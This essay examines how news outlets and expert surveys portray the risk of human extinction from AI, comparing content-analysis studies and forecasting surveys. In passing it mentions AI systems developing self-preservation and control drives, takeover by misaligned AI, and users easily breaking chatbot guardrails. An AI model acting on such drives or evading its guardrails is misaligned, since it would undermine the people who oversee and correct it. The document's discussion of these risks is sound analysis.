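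Newport argues that the companies are behaving monstrously whether or not they believe their products could destroy humanity. If they do believe it, they are morally obliged to stop at once and do everything they can to stop their competitors. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

A company could answer that it believes in the danger, but that leaving the field to more reckless rivals would make things worse. Coxon described this as Anthropic's reasoning, and resigned because he considered it a "hubristic gamble". Newport's analogy leaves this answer out, because one carmaker's burning trucks don't become more dangerous when another carmaker falls behind. The answer is convenient, since any company in a race could give it. It would be more persuasive from a company that had committed to stopping if its rivals did.

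One of Newport's readers made a different objection in the comments, that a rule requiring companies to either stop or keep quiet would encourage them to conceal grave risks they know about, as fossil fuel companies went to great lengths to do in the 1970s. Newport does ask companies to affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage, but if Hubinger's estimate is sincere, the public is better off knowing it.

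The day after Coxon's thread, Newport returned to the subject in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He no longer suggests that the companies might be pretending, and guesses instead that a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence drives them. He doubts that AI agents built on language models could become superintelligent, but he thinks enormous harm could come from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He wants companies to stop making these agents more powerful, and says that this would cost them almost nothing, though he gives no figures.

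This criticism is more useful than "doom trolling" because it identifies something specific that a legislator could restrict. It also concedes that part of the danger is real. But the headline is unfair, because Hubinger warned that AI might kill people and did not threaten anyone.

### Do warnings sell AI?

In 2023, critics suggested that talk of extinction was a form of advertising. By September 2026, the companies had much more money at stake. Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, Nolan reported, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering. Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Critics also suspected the companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

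Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left two months before any of his equity vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he isn't entirely disinterested. But he had accused OpenAI too, and a ban on improving models would be unlikely to raise its share price.

Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic, so Coxon's answer doesn't apply to them. The better defence is what they wrote, because a company might advertise its product as dangerously powerful, but it would be odd to add that it doesn't know how to control the next version. Axios also reported that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly "spooked" in conversations over several months. If the fear were only for show, they would have had less reason to express it in private. Companies must also disclose serious risks to investors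 before listing their shares, so they have a legal reason to mention extinction as well as a commercial one.

Even a sincere warning can help sales, because an investor may hear "powerful enough to end humanity" and conclude that the technology must be very valuable. Researchers could test this by showing the warnings to some investors but not others and comparing what each group would pay for shares. Neither Newport nor Benthall, who also pointed to the timing of the share offerings, cites such a study.

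On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A hoax is a deliberate deception, and Coxon's lost equity and his colleagues' agreement are both evidence against that. Trump would have had a stronger case if he had called the researchers sincere but mistaken, as Yann LeCun does. By early November, Trump had softened his position, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

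## What counts of news coverage show

Coxon's post and TIME's cover about the end of humanity are memorable partly because they were unusual, so researchers must also count ordinary articles to find out how often the news raises the risk of extinction. In a sample from 27 countries, about 7 percent of the articles that reported any harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. Yet other researchers found impending danger in more than a third of British headlines, and others complain that reporters repeat the AI industry's claims uncritically. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things at different times.

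### Counting by hand and by software

All of these figures come from content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts. Researchers choose the outlets, dates and search terms, then write a codebook that defines each category. Several people code the same articles separately, and a statistic compares their rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the score is high enough, the coders divide up the remaining articles.

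Software can cover far more text than human coders can. Some programs search for particular words or names, and others group articles that use similar vocabulary. In newer studies, a language model applies the codebook. Researchers usually check the program's results against a sample that people have coded.

The choice between people and software can change the findings dramatically. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, tried both on coverage from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States between November 2020 and November 2022. The two methods gave very different pictures of who speaks about AI:

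| Speakers | Share when people coded | Share when software coded |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The software searched for named people and organizations that were the subject of a sentence. Reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles, so it missed most of their commentary. Politicians usually appear with a name and a title, and the software didn't distinguish between those talking about AI and those doing something else in the story, so "President Macron toured a robot factory" could count as a political voice. Even with journalists left out, politicians make up 9 percent of the remaining voices in the hand count and 38 percent in the software count.

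The methods also gave different results for tone. The most common frame in both was progress, which covers AI's practical uses as well as concrete dangers such as misuse. The human coders rated most of these passages favourable, while the software rated most of them unfavourable because it relied on combinations of words and missed the context. For example, "The program spots cancer early and prevents fraud" is praise, but "cancer" and "fraud" usually signal bad news.

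A researcher who had used only the software would have concluded that the coverage was gloomy and featured many politicians. Human coding also has problems. Zai and colleagues needed eleven coders, whose agreement on frames was 0.70, so even trained readers sometimes saw different frames in the same article.

### How often extinction comes up

The 7 percent figure comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used GDELT, a database that tracks online news, to find English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They could download only 42,853 of them, about a quarter, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarize any harms in each. It found harms in 16,312 articles.

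Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could count towards several categories:

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Invasion of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
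| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six. Economic risks appeared in about 25 percent of the articles, more than three times as often as existential risk. If agenda-setting theory is right, these articles would have done far more to make readers think about jobs than about extinction.

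The share of all AI news is even smaller. About 1,180 of the 42,853 articles the researchers downloaded, or 2.8 percent, mentioned an existential risk. This category also includes wars and cyber conflicts that result from losing control of AI, so the share that mentioned human extinction was probably lower.

These figures are approximate. The researchers defined twelve categories but dropped six that GPT-4o recognized poorly, so existential risk's rank among all twelve is unknown. In the hand-coded sample, the model put about 15 percent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. Such errors matter most for rare subjects. Suppose 5 percent of articles mention an existential risk, and the model finds them all but also wrongly includes 2 percent of the other articles. The measured share would be 6.9 percent, and more than a quarter of the articles in the category wouldn't belong there.

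The figure is also an average over 34 months, so it can't show how high the share rose during the public warnings of spring 2023. Someone who followed AI news only during those weeks could reasonably have thought that extinction was a major theme.

Paywalled newspapers also rarely mentioned extinction, at least before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in which AI was a central topic. Three graduate students coded each article for up to 40 features. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used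 them tended to criticize them as hype.

Although Vicsek and colleagues published their results in 2026, the newspaper articles they studied date from July 2021 to June 2022. The results are a useful baseline for later coverage, but they don't show how these newspapers cover extinction now.

### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage from the six months before the release with coverage from the six months after it. The study uses 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India.

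Their software labelled every sentence about AI with "semantic frames", which are much narrower than the frames Robert Entman described. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind. The verb "warn", for example, implies a speaker and a topic of the warning. The researchers chose the semantic frames about danger and counted them.

After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but the number of articles about AI grew from 132 a month to 842. Multiplying the two gives about 50 articles a month with danger language before the release and 377 afterwards, more than seven times as many. A regular reader would have seen many more alarming stories even if the share had stayed the same.

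The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages in the text show a rise of just over sixfold, an example of how summaries can inflate numbers.

Danger language doesn't always present AI as the danger, since an article may praise AI for preventing fraud. Two people therefore read 200 sentences with danger language from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. The increase came mainly from mentions of specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, and from references to "AI risks" that didn't say what might happen. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent. Some writers may have had extinction in mind, though readers couldn't have known that from the sentences.

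Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, found a similar mood in British newspapers. They sorted 671 headlines from January to May 2023 into themes by hand. The largest theme, "impending danger", accounted for 248 headlines, or 37 percent. Another 26 percent explained what AI was or described a new product, and only a minority presented a useful application of AI. The number of headlines about AI rose fivefold between January and May.

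The 37 percent of British headlines in this theme were not all about extinction. In one, Elon Musk warns of "annihilation", but another is about robots taking people's jobs. Headlines are also a poor guide to the articles beneath them, because editors write them to attract attention. Roe and Perkins cite earlier research showing that headlines may do so even when this misleads readers about the text.

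Both studies end in the last two days of May 2023, just as the 22-word statement, the best-known warning about extinction, came out. They show that the press was already becoming more alarmed, but they exclude most of the reaction to the statement.

### Left, right and different countries

In Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study, 9.0 percent of articles reporting harm in Europe and the Middle East covered existential risk, the highest share of any region. The share was 6.7 percent in North America and lowest in Africa. The sample consisted of English-language newspapers, which may not be typical of the press in countries where most people read another language, and it included nothing from Latin America.

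Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risks in 23.1 percent of their articles and societal risks in 61.5 percent, but there were very few of these outlets. Both Oceania percentages would fit a total of just 13 articles, with three mentioning existential risks and eight mentioning societal ones.

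The same three researchers looked more closely at American politics in a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They took 12,385 articles reporting harms in six countries from the same database and period, so the two samples probably overlap. This time they used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's list of seven risk categories, which has no separate category for extinction. Extinction belongs under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots that break their own rules.

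That category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, nearly three times the 7.2 percent that existential risk received in the 27-country study. Many of the articles in it are about machines that don't work, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of American stories about AI harm are about machines out of control.

Within the category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, such as ChatGPT, whose "crude guardrails" users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this difference with quotations rather than counts, so its size is unclear.

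Extinction wasn't the main AI story in right-leaning American outlets, however. They reported misuse of AI in 43 percent of their articles on harms, and discrimination or toxic content in 36 percent. Much of this coverage was about politics, such as fears that the government would "make AI woke" or that ChatGPT would favour leftists. Left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories and discriminate against people of colour. Both sides used partisan language on these subjects, but the researchers didn't find it in stories about AI safety.

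Roe and Perkins found no difference between left-wing and right-wing British newspapers in how they presented impending danger. So the political gap may be mainly American, or it may appear in articles but not headlines. The gap was small even in the 27-country study, where more than 90 percent of articles on each side did not mention existential risk.

### Who gets quoted

Companies have a large voice in AI news, and campaigners have a very small one. Vicsek and colleagues recorded who appeared in their 208 articles and whether each article mainly stressed AI's costs or its benefits:

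| Source quoted | Articles | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 30% |
| Researcher or engineer outside a company | 134 | 34% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 63% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% |

The sources' interests mattered more than their job titles. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product described, including university researchers who had built it, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits, compared with only 12 percent of the articles that quoted no such people. But about a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties were still mainly critical, because the reporters added their own objections.

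These figures can't show that the sources caused the tone. A reporter who has already decided to write about biased software will probably call an activist, and one covering a product launch will call the company. Whether or not the sources caused the tone, readers rarely hear a critic respond to a launch.

Zai and colleagues seem to contradict the finding about politicians. In the articles they hand-coded, politicians and businesspeople were the most euphoric speakers, while members of civil society were the most likely to describe AI in apocalyptic terms. But Vicsek's coders judged the whole article and Zai's judged what each speaker argued, so their results can differ when, for example, a minister praises AI in an article that is mainly about its failures.

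A few experts receive much of the attention in AI coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the media space and only 6 percent of the experts were women. The second finding supports Luba Kassova's complaint about the missing "godmothers" of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues also cite a study of four outlets in which about 200 of the 3,098 articles were by Cade Metz, who broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google. The habits of a few reporters and the opinions of a few experts could therefore noticeably affect what readers learn about extinction risk.

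### How coverage can be both alarmed and promotional

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed research on news coverage of AI in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and concluded that the coverage is generally positive and led by industry. The institute's 2018 study of British media found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to a company's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found "very few critical voices", and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive judgments and an emphasis on economics.

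Roe and Perkins cite the same 2018 study for almost the opposite point, that British media had concentrated on sensational existential threats instead of more urgent and realistic dangers. Nielsen, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges that there are stories about killer robots but doesn't think they dominate.

Timing explains part of the conflict. Most of the evidence of optimistic coverage comes from before ChatGPT, as Nielsen points out, while the clearest evidence of alarm comes from the first half of 2023. Outlets also differ. Even in a single year of coverage from three American newspapers, Vicsek and colleagues found that 58 percent of the Wall Street Journal's articles mainly stressed benefits, compared with 29 percent of the Washington Post's.

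The unit of counting matters at least as much. Imagine an article headlined "New AI model speeds up the search for medicines". It quotes a delighted chief executive at length, and near the end it adds, "Some researchers warn that AI could wipe out humanity." Each team would probably record it differently:

| Who is counting | What they would record |
|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | A headline about something useful that AI can do |
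| Vicsek and colleagues | An article that mainly stresses benefits |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | An article that contains danger language |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27-country study | An article that reports an existential risk |

All four results would be correct. A critic of hype could cite the first two and a critic of doom-mongering the other two, although all four describe the same article.

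Alarm can also come from industry, so coverage that relies heavily on companies can still be frightening. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement about extinction, a researcher coding the coverage would have recorded both company sources and a grave danger in the same story. Ryazanov and colleagues found that language about danger and references to leaders both became more common after ChatGPT.

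The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. They characterise the coverage as a story of "open-ended technological inevitability" rather than as either hype or alarm. In this story, AI will certainly transform society but nobody knows how. All three newspapers commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that treating AI as unavoidable serves large technology companies, even in critical articles, because it leaves little room for people who want to refuse the technology. A warning about extinction can have the same effect if it presents superintelligence as coming whatever anyone decides. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's article treated it as avoidable, since both demanded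 that people stop building it.

The summary gives no counts, so it can't show how many articles followed this pattern. But the idea explains why counting positive and negative articles may miss something they share.

Evidence up to late 2024 shows fairly clearly that danger of some kind was a common theme in AI coverage and that extinction was a small part of it. People who complained that the press talked of little besides extinction were wrong about the amount of coverage, though they may have been right about what readers noticed. These studies count a front-page story the same as one that almost nobody opened. If every extinction story had five times the audience of other AI stories, a ratio borrowed from Steve Rose's two Guardian articles, stories that made up 3 percent of AI coverage would account for about 13 percent of the AI coverage people read.

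### Social media

Researchers know less about how often people discuss extinction on social media. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023.

Their software placed words that people use in similar contexts close together, then looked for clusters that formed a topic. One Twitter topic was existential risk, with "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out" as its nearest words. A topic like this can include jokes and rebuttals as well as sincere warnings, because people who dismiss the danger use many of the same words. In the newspapers, a related topic combined "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons", so it mixed fears about humanity's future with the campaign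 against killer robots.

Twitter posts dealt relatively more with social issues such as European law, while newspapers dealt more with the parts of AI systems, such as smart home devices. This suggests that people who follow AI on social media may hear more argument about its consequences than newspaper readers do. However, verified accounts weren't typical of Twitter's users, let alone of the public.

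Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can lose its call for action as people pass it on. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "Superintelligence is coming", which could excite investors instead of slowing them down. They note that Sam Altman has described Yudkowsky as critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though Yudkowsky wants to stop work on superintelligence. They didn't measure how often messages change like this. Stronger words don't always help. An interviewee they call Sergio said of terms like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

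The Twitter data stop on 20 April 2023, shortly before the company closed the service that researchers used to collect posts. They cover the pause letter but not Hinton's resignation or the 22-word statement. There is a view count for Coxon's thread, but no comparable analysis of what people wrote in response.

### Nothing after October 2024

None of these studies includes an article published after October 2024, so they miss the AI 2027 scenario, the attack on Hugging Face and all of autumn 2026, including the coverage of Coxon's resignation. The share of stories about extinction probably rose in September 2026, but none of these studies measured it.

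A first estimate of coverage in autumn 2026 need not take long. Roe and Perkins published their count of headlines in the same year that the newspapers printed them, although Vicsek and colleagues' article appeared three and a half years after the last newspaper story in their sample. The estimate would be most useful if the researchers coded headlines and texts separately, gave extinction its own category, and compared the same outlets before and after 8 September. Following those outlets for several more months would show whether Coxon's post changed the level of coverage lastingly or only for a few weeks.

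## How far AI experts disagree, and how the disagreement is reported

Much of the press coverage of AI experts focuses on a handful of scientists, so readers can easily mistake their disagreements for those of the whole field. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of less famous people find that opinion is less neatly divided. Most respondents think catastrophic risk deserves attention, but far fewer think catastrophe is likely, and the typical estimate of its likelihood depends heavily on whom the researchers ask.

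### The godfathers' quarrel

In October 2023 Yann LeCun used Facebook to ask experts who don't believe in AI extinction threats to speak up, and ended up debating Yoshua Bengio. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* reported the exchange and placed Geoffrey Hinton on "Team AI Might Kill Us All", so LeCun was the only one of the three godfathers on the other side.

The story gives the views of three men but not how many researchers share them. A reporter who quotes the most famous person on each side would write the same article whether 95 out of 100 researchers agreed with LeCun and five with Hinton, or the other way round.

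Reporting the disagreement as a duel also favours people with extreme views. The median estimate in AI Impacts' largest survey was 5 percent, well above LeCun's and well below Hinton's. A researcher who would say 2 percent is represented by neither man, and disagrees with each of them less sharply than they disagree with each other.

Public debates have the same problem, because they need equal teams however expert opinion is divided. In one debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

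Polling a handful of experts reveals little about what most experts think. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts said no. Suppose the five had been picked at random. If 70 percent of all experts would have said yes, the chance of at least three noes would have been 16 percent. If only 20 percent would have said yes, the chance of at least two yeses would have been 26 percent. The result is therefore compatible with a majority of experts on either side, so the article is more useful for the experts' reasons than for the tally.

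### A tool or an agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. About one in ten replied, and the final sample was 111. These respondents rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from interviews with 42 AI experts.

The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Respondents in the second saw AI as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

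Among the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. A newspaper reporter could present someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated as either a believer or a sceptic, depending on which half of the opinion the reporter quoted.

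Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Of those asked, 63 percent had never heard of it or knew it only by name. The paper's abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by reporting that only 21 percent "had heard of" the idea, when that was the share who knew it well or fairly well.

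People who knew more about AI safety ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

Familiarity with AI safety concepts may explain some of the disagreement, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. If so, teaching the concept to other experts might not change their opinions.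 About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study, and they would naturally be both well informed and worried.

Field gave each participant one of four texts to read: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. However, only 87 participants got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading also tells us little about the effect of knowing a field well.

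### Specialists against forecasters

The largest gap between two groups of experts appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for giving persuasive reasons.

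Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for the year 2100:

| Risk from AI by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds over months of discussion, which did little to close the gap.

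Part of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. When a later survey asked participants to assume that it would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement remained. Only about 20 AI specialists answered these questions, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

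The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Superforecasters forecast as a hobby, but a busy scientist who spends months debating human extinction with strangers may be unusual in other ways too.

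The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares how superforecasters and specialists did on the 38 questions with known answers. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, which weakens the case for siding with the superforecasters because of their record. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent.

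The tournament measured the disagreement carefully, but its results couldn't show whether the specialists were right about extinction. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to hold one view of long-term risk than another.

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, three years before the experts'. Panelists were asked when most of them would agree that such AI exists, not when it will exist, so their answers are partly predictions of other people's opinions. Readers had objected that the institute's *Introducing LEAP* blurred this difference in an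 earlier result, and the institute revised the text.

The next round of questions appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, a reversal of the usual order, in which experts give the higher probability. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. A headline that used either number without its condition would mislead readers.

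Public attention can also change experts' estimates, so a warning that persuades enough people may make experts less pessimistic. In another of the institute's projects, six participants who were worried about AI lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

### Choose the experts, choose the headline

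The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 of the leaders and thinkers due to attend the Summit on Existential Security agreed to publish their answers to a survey. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with individual answers from 5 to 95 percent. Most of them probably had AI in mind, but the question did not mention it, so these figures should not be reported as estimates of the risk from AI.

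Some of these respondents thought extinction was much less likely than disempowerment. As a group, the respondents leaned slightly towards spending less of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Readers who saw only the 25 percent figure would hardly have guessed that 43 of the 59 wanted to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

The organizers acknowledged that most of their guests had already concluded that such risks deserve dedicated work. One critic within the field went further, estimating that the guests' circles account for about 30 percent of thinking on the subject and complaining that many guests had read influential memos about power grabs before taking the survey. The organizers replied that many had probably taken the survey first.

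A broader panel gave an almost equally alarming figure for a much less severe harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts gave on average at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

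The news site IDM reported the finding under the headline *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses without a single death, though a reader of the headline might well picture the end of civilization. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. The tournament's AI specialists gave that a 0.35 percent chance by 2030, and much of the gap between their figure and the study's 21.5 percent must come from the definitions.

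It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks. If each had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. The risks overlap, since a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings, and the experts never estimated the combined probability. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own specialty, which may be the ones that worry them most.

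Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, contrasts the answers with years of headlines about AI "doomers". AI Impacts' surveys asked a different question and got a very different result, but the findings are compatible, because someone can see a 10 percent chance of extinction this century and still worry more about disinformation next year.

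Here are the main results side by side:

| Who answered | Result | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | 3% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |
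| AI risk experts, 2025 | 21.5% (mean) | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, such as a million deaths |
| AI researchers in over 90 countries | 3% (share of people) | Existential risk as the greatest worry |

The phrase "AI experts say" could introduce any of these figures except the superforecasters'. The two 3 percent entries can't be compared, since one is a probability and the other is a share of respondents.

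The mix of experts surveyed can change the result even when the wording stays the same. Field asked experts how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated, with 3 as neutral and higher scores meaning more agreement. The average was 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Academics made up two-thirds of the sample, so the overall average was 3.13, just on the side of agreement, but it would have been 2.80, just on the side of disagreement, if each group had counted equally.

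None of these groups is a neutral judge of the risk. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but their careers depend on building them. Safety specialists have thought hardest about how AI could go wrong, and many chose the work because they were already afraid. Ethicists study what AI does to people now, and some compete with the safety specialists for money and attention. Ethicists are also the hardest group to find in these figures, because AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences, and Saeri and colleagues' averages combine ethicists with engineers and policy advisers. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, and in 2022 they badly underestimated AI.

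Nearly everyone who knows enough to judge the risk of extinction from AI has a stake in the answer, so reporters can't exclude everyone with a stake. They can only say which group gave an answer and how its members came to be in it.

### A false consensus or a false split?

Critics of AI coverage make two opposite complaints. The first is that the press invents a consensus of fear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Freethink, traces the funding of hundreds of organizations devoted to AI extinction risk to three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. If she is right, readers could mistake agreement among groups with the same few backers for independent agreement.

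This complaint is true only if news stories give the impression that most experts fear extinction, and most experts do not. The slogan "half of AI researchers" came close to giving that impression. "Experts warn" is vaguer, because it is accurate even if only two experts have given a warning.

The second complaint is that the press invents an even split, as American newspapers once did over the causes of global warming. This would require stories to give both sides equal room when expert opinion is lopsided. Whether it is lopsided depends on the proposition:

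| Proposition | Experts who agree | Would equal room mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Yes, it would understate the concern |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | Not much |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 41–51%, depending on the question | Not much |
| Existential risk is my greatest worry about AI | 3% | Yes, it would overstate the concern |

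The first two rows come from Field's small sample, the third from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the last from the London team. In the second row, some of the other 57 percent had no opinion either way.

Both complaints are therefore true of some stories. An article understates how many experts are concerned if it asks whether the danger deserves any attention and gives half its space to someone who says no. An article that reports extinction as AI researchers' greatest fear is wrong about nearly all of those researchers. A single article could easily make both mistakes by opening with frightened scientists and then quoting LeCun dismissing the whole subject.

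How often either happens is unknown. The content analyses of AI news counted topics, frames and the people quoted, but not what stories implied about experts in general. Coders could record every phrase such as "most researchers" or "a growing number of scientists", note the exact claim attached to it, and compare the phrase with the results of a survey that asked about the same claim.

### What readers believe experts think

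Very few studies have asked the public what share of AI experts expect a catastrophe. Researchers have mostly compared the public's own opinions with those of experts. Pew Research Center (2025) did this for the United States, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) did it for attitudes to AI's risks and benefits.

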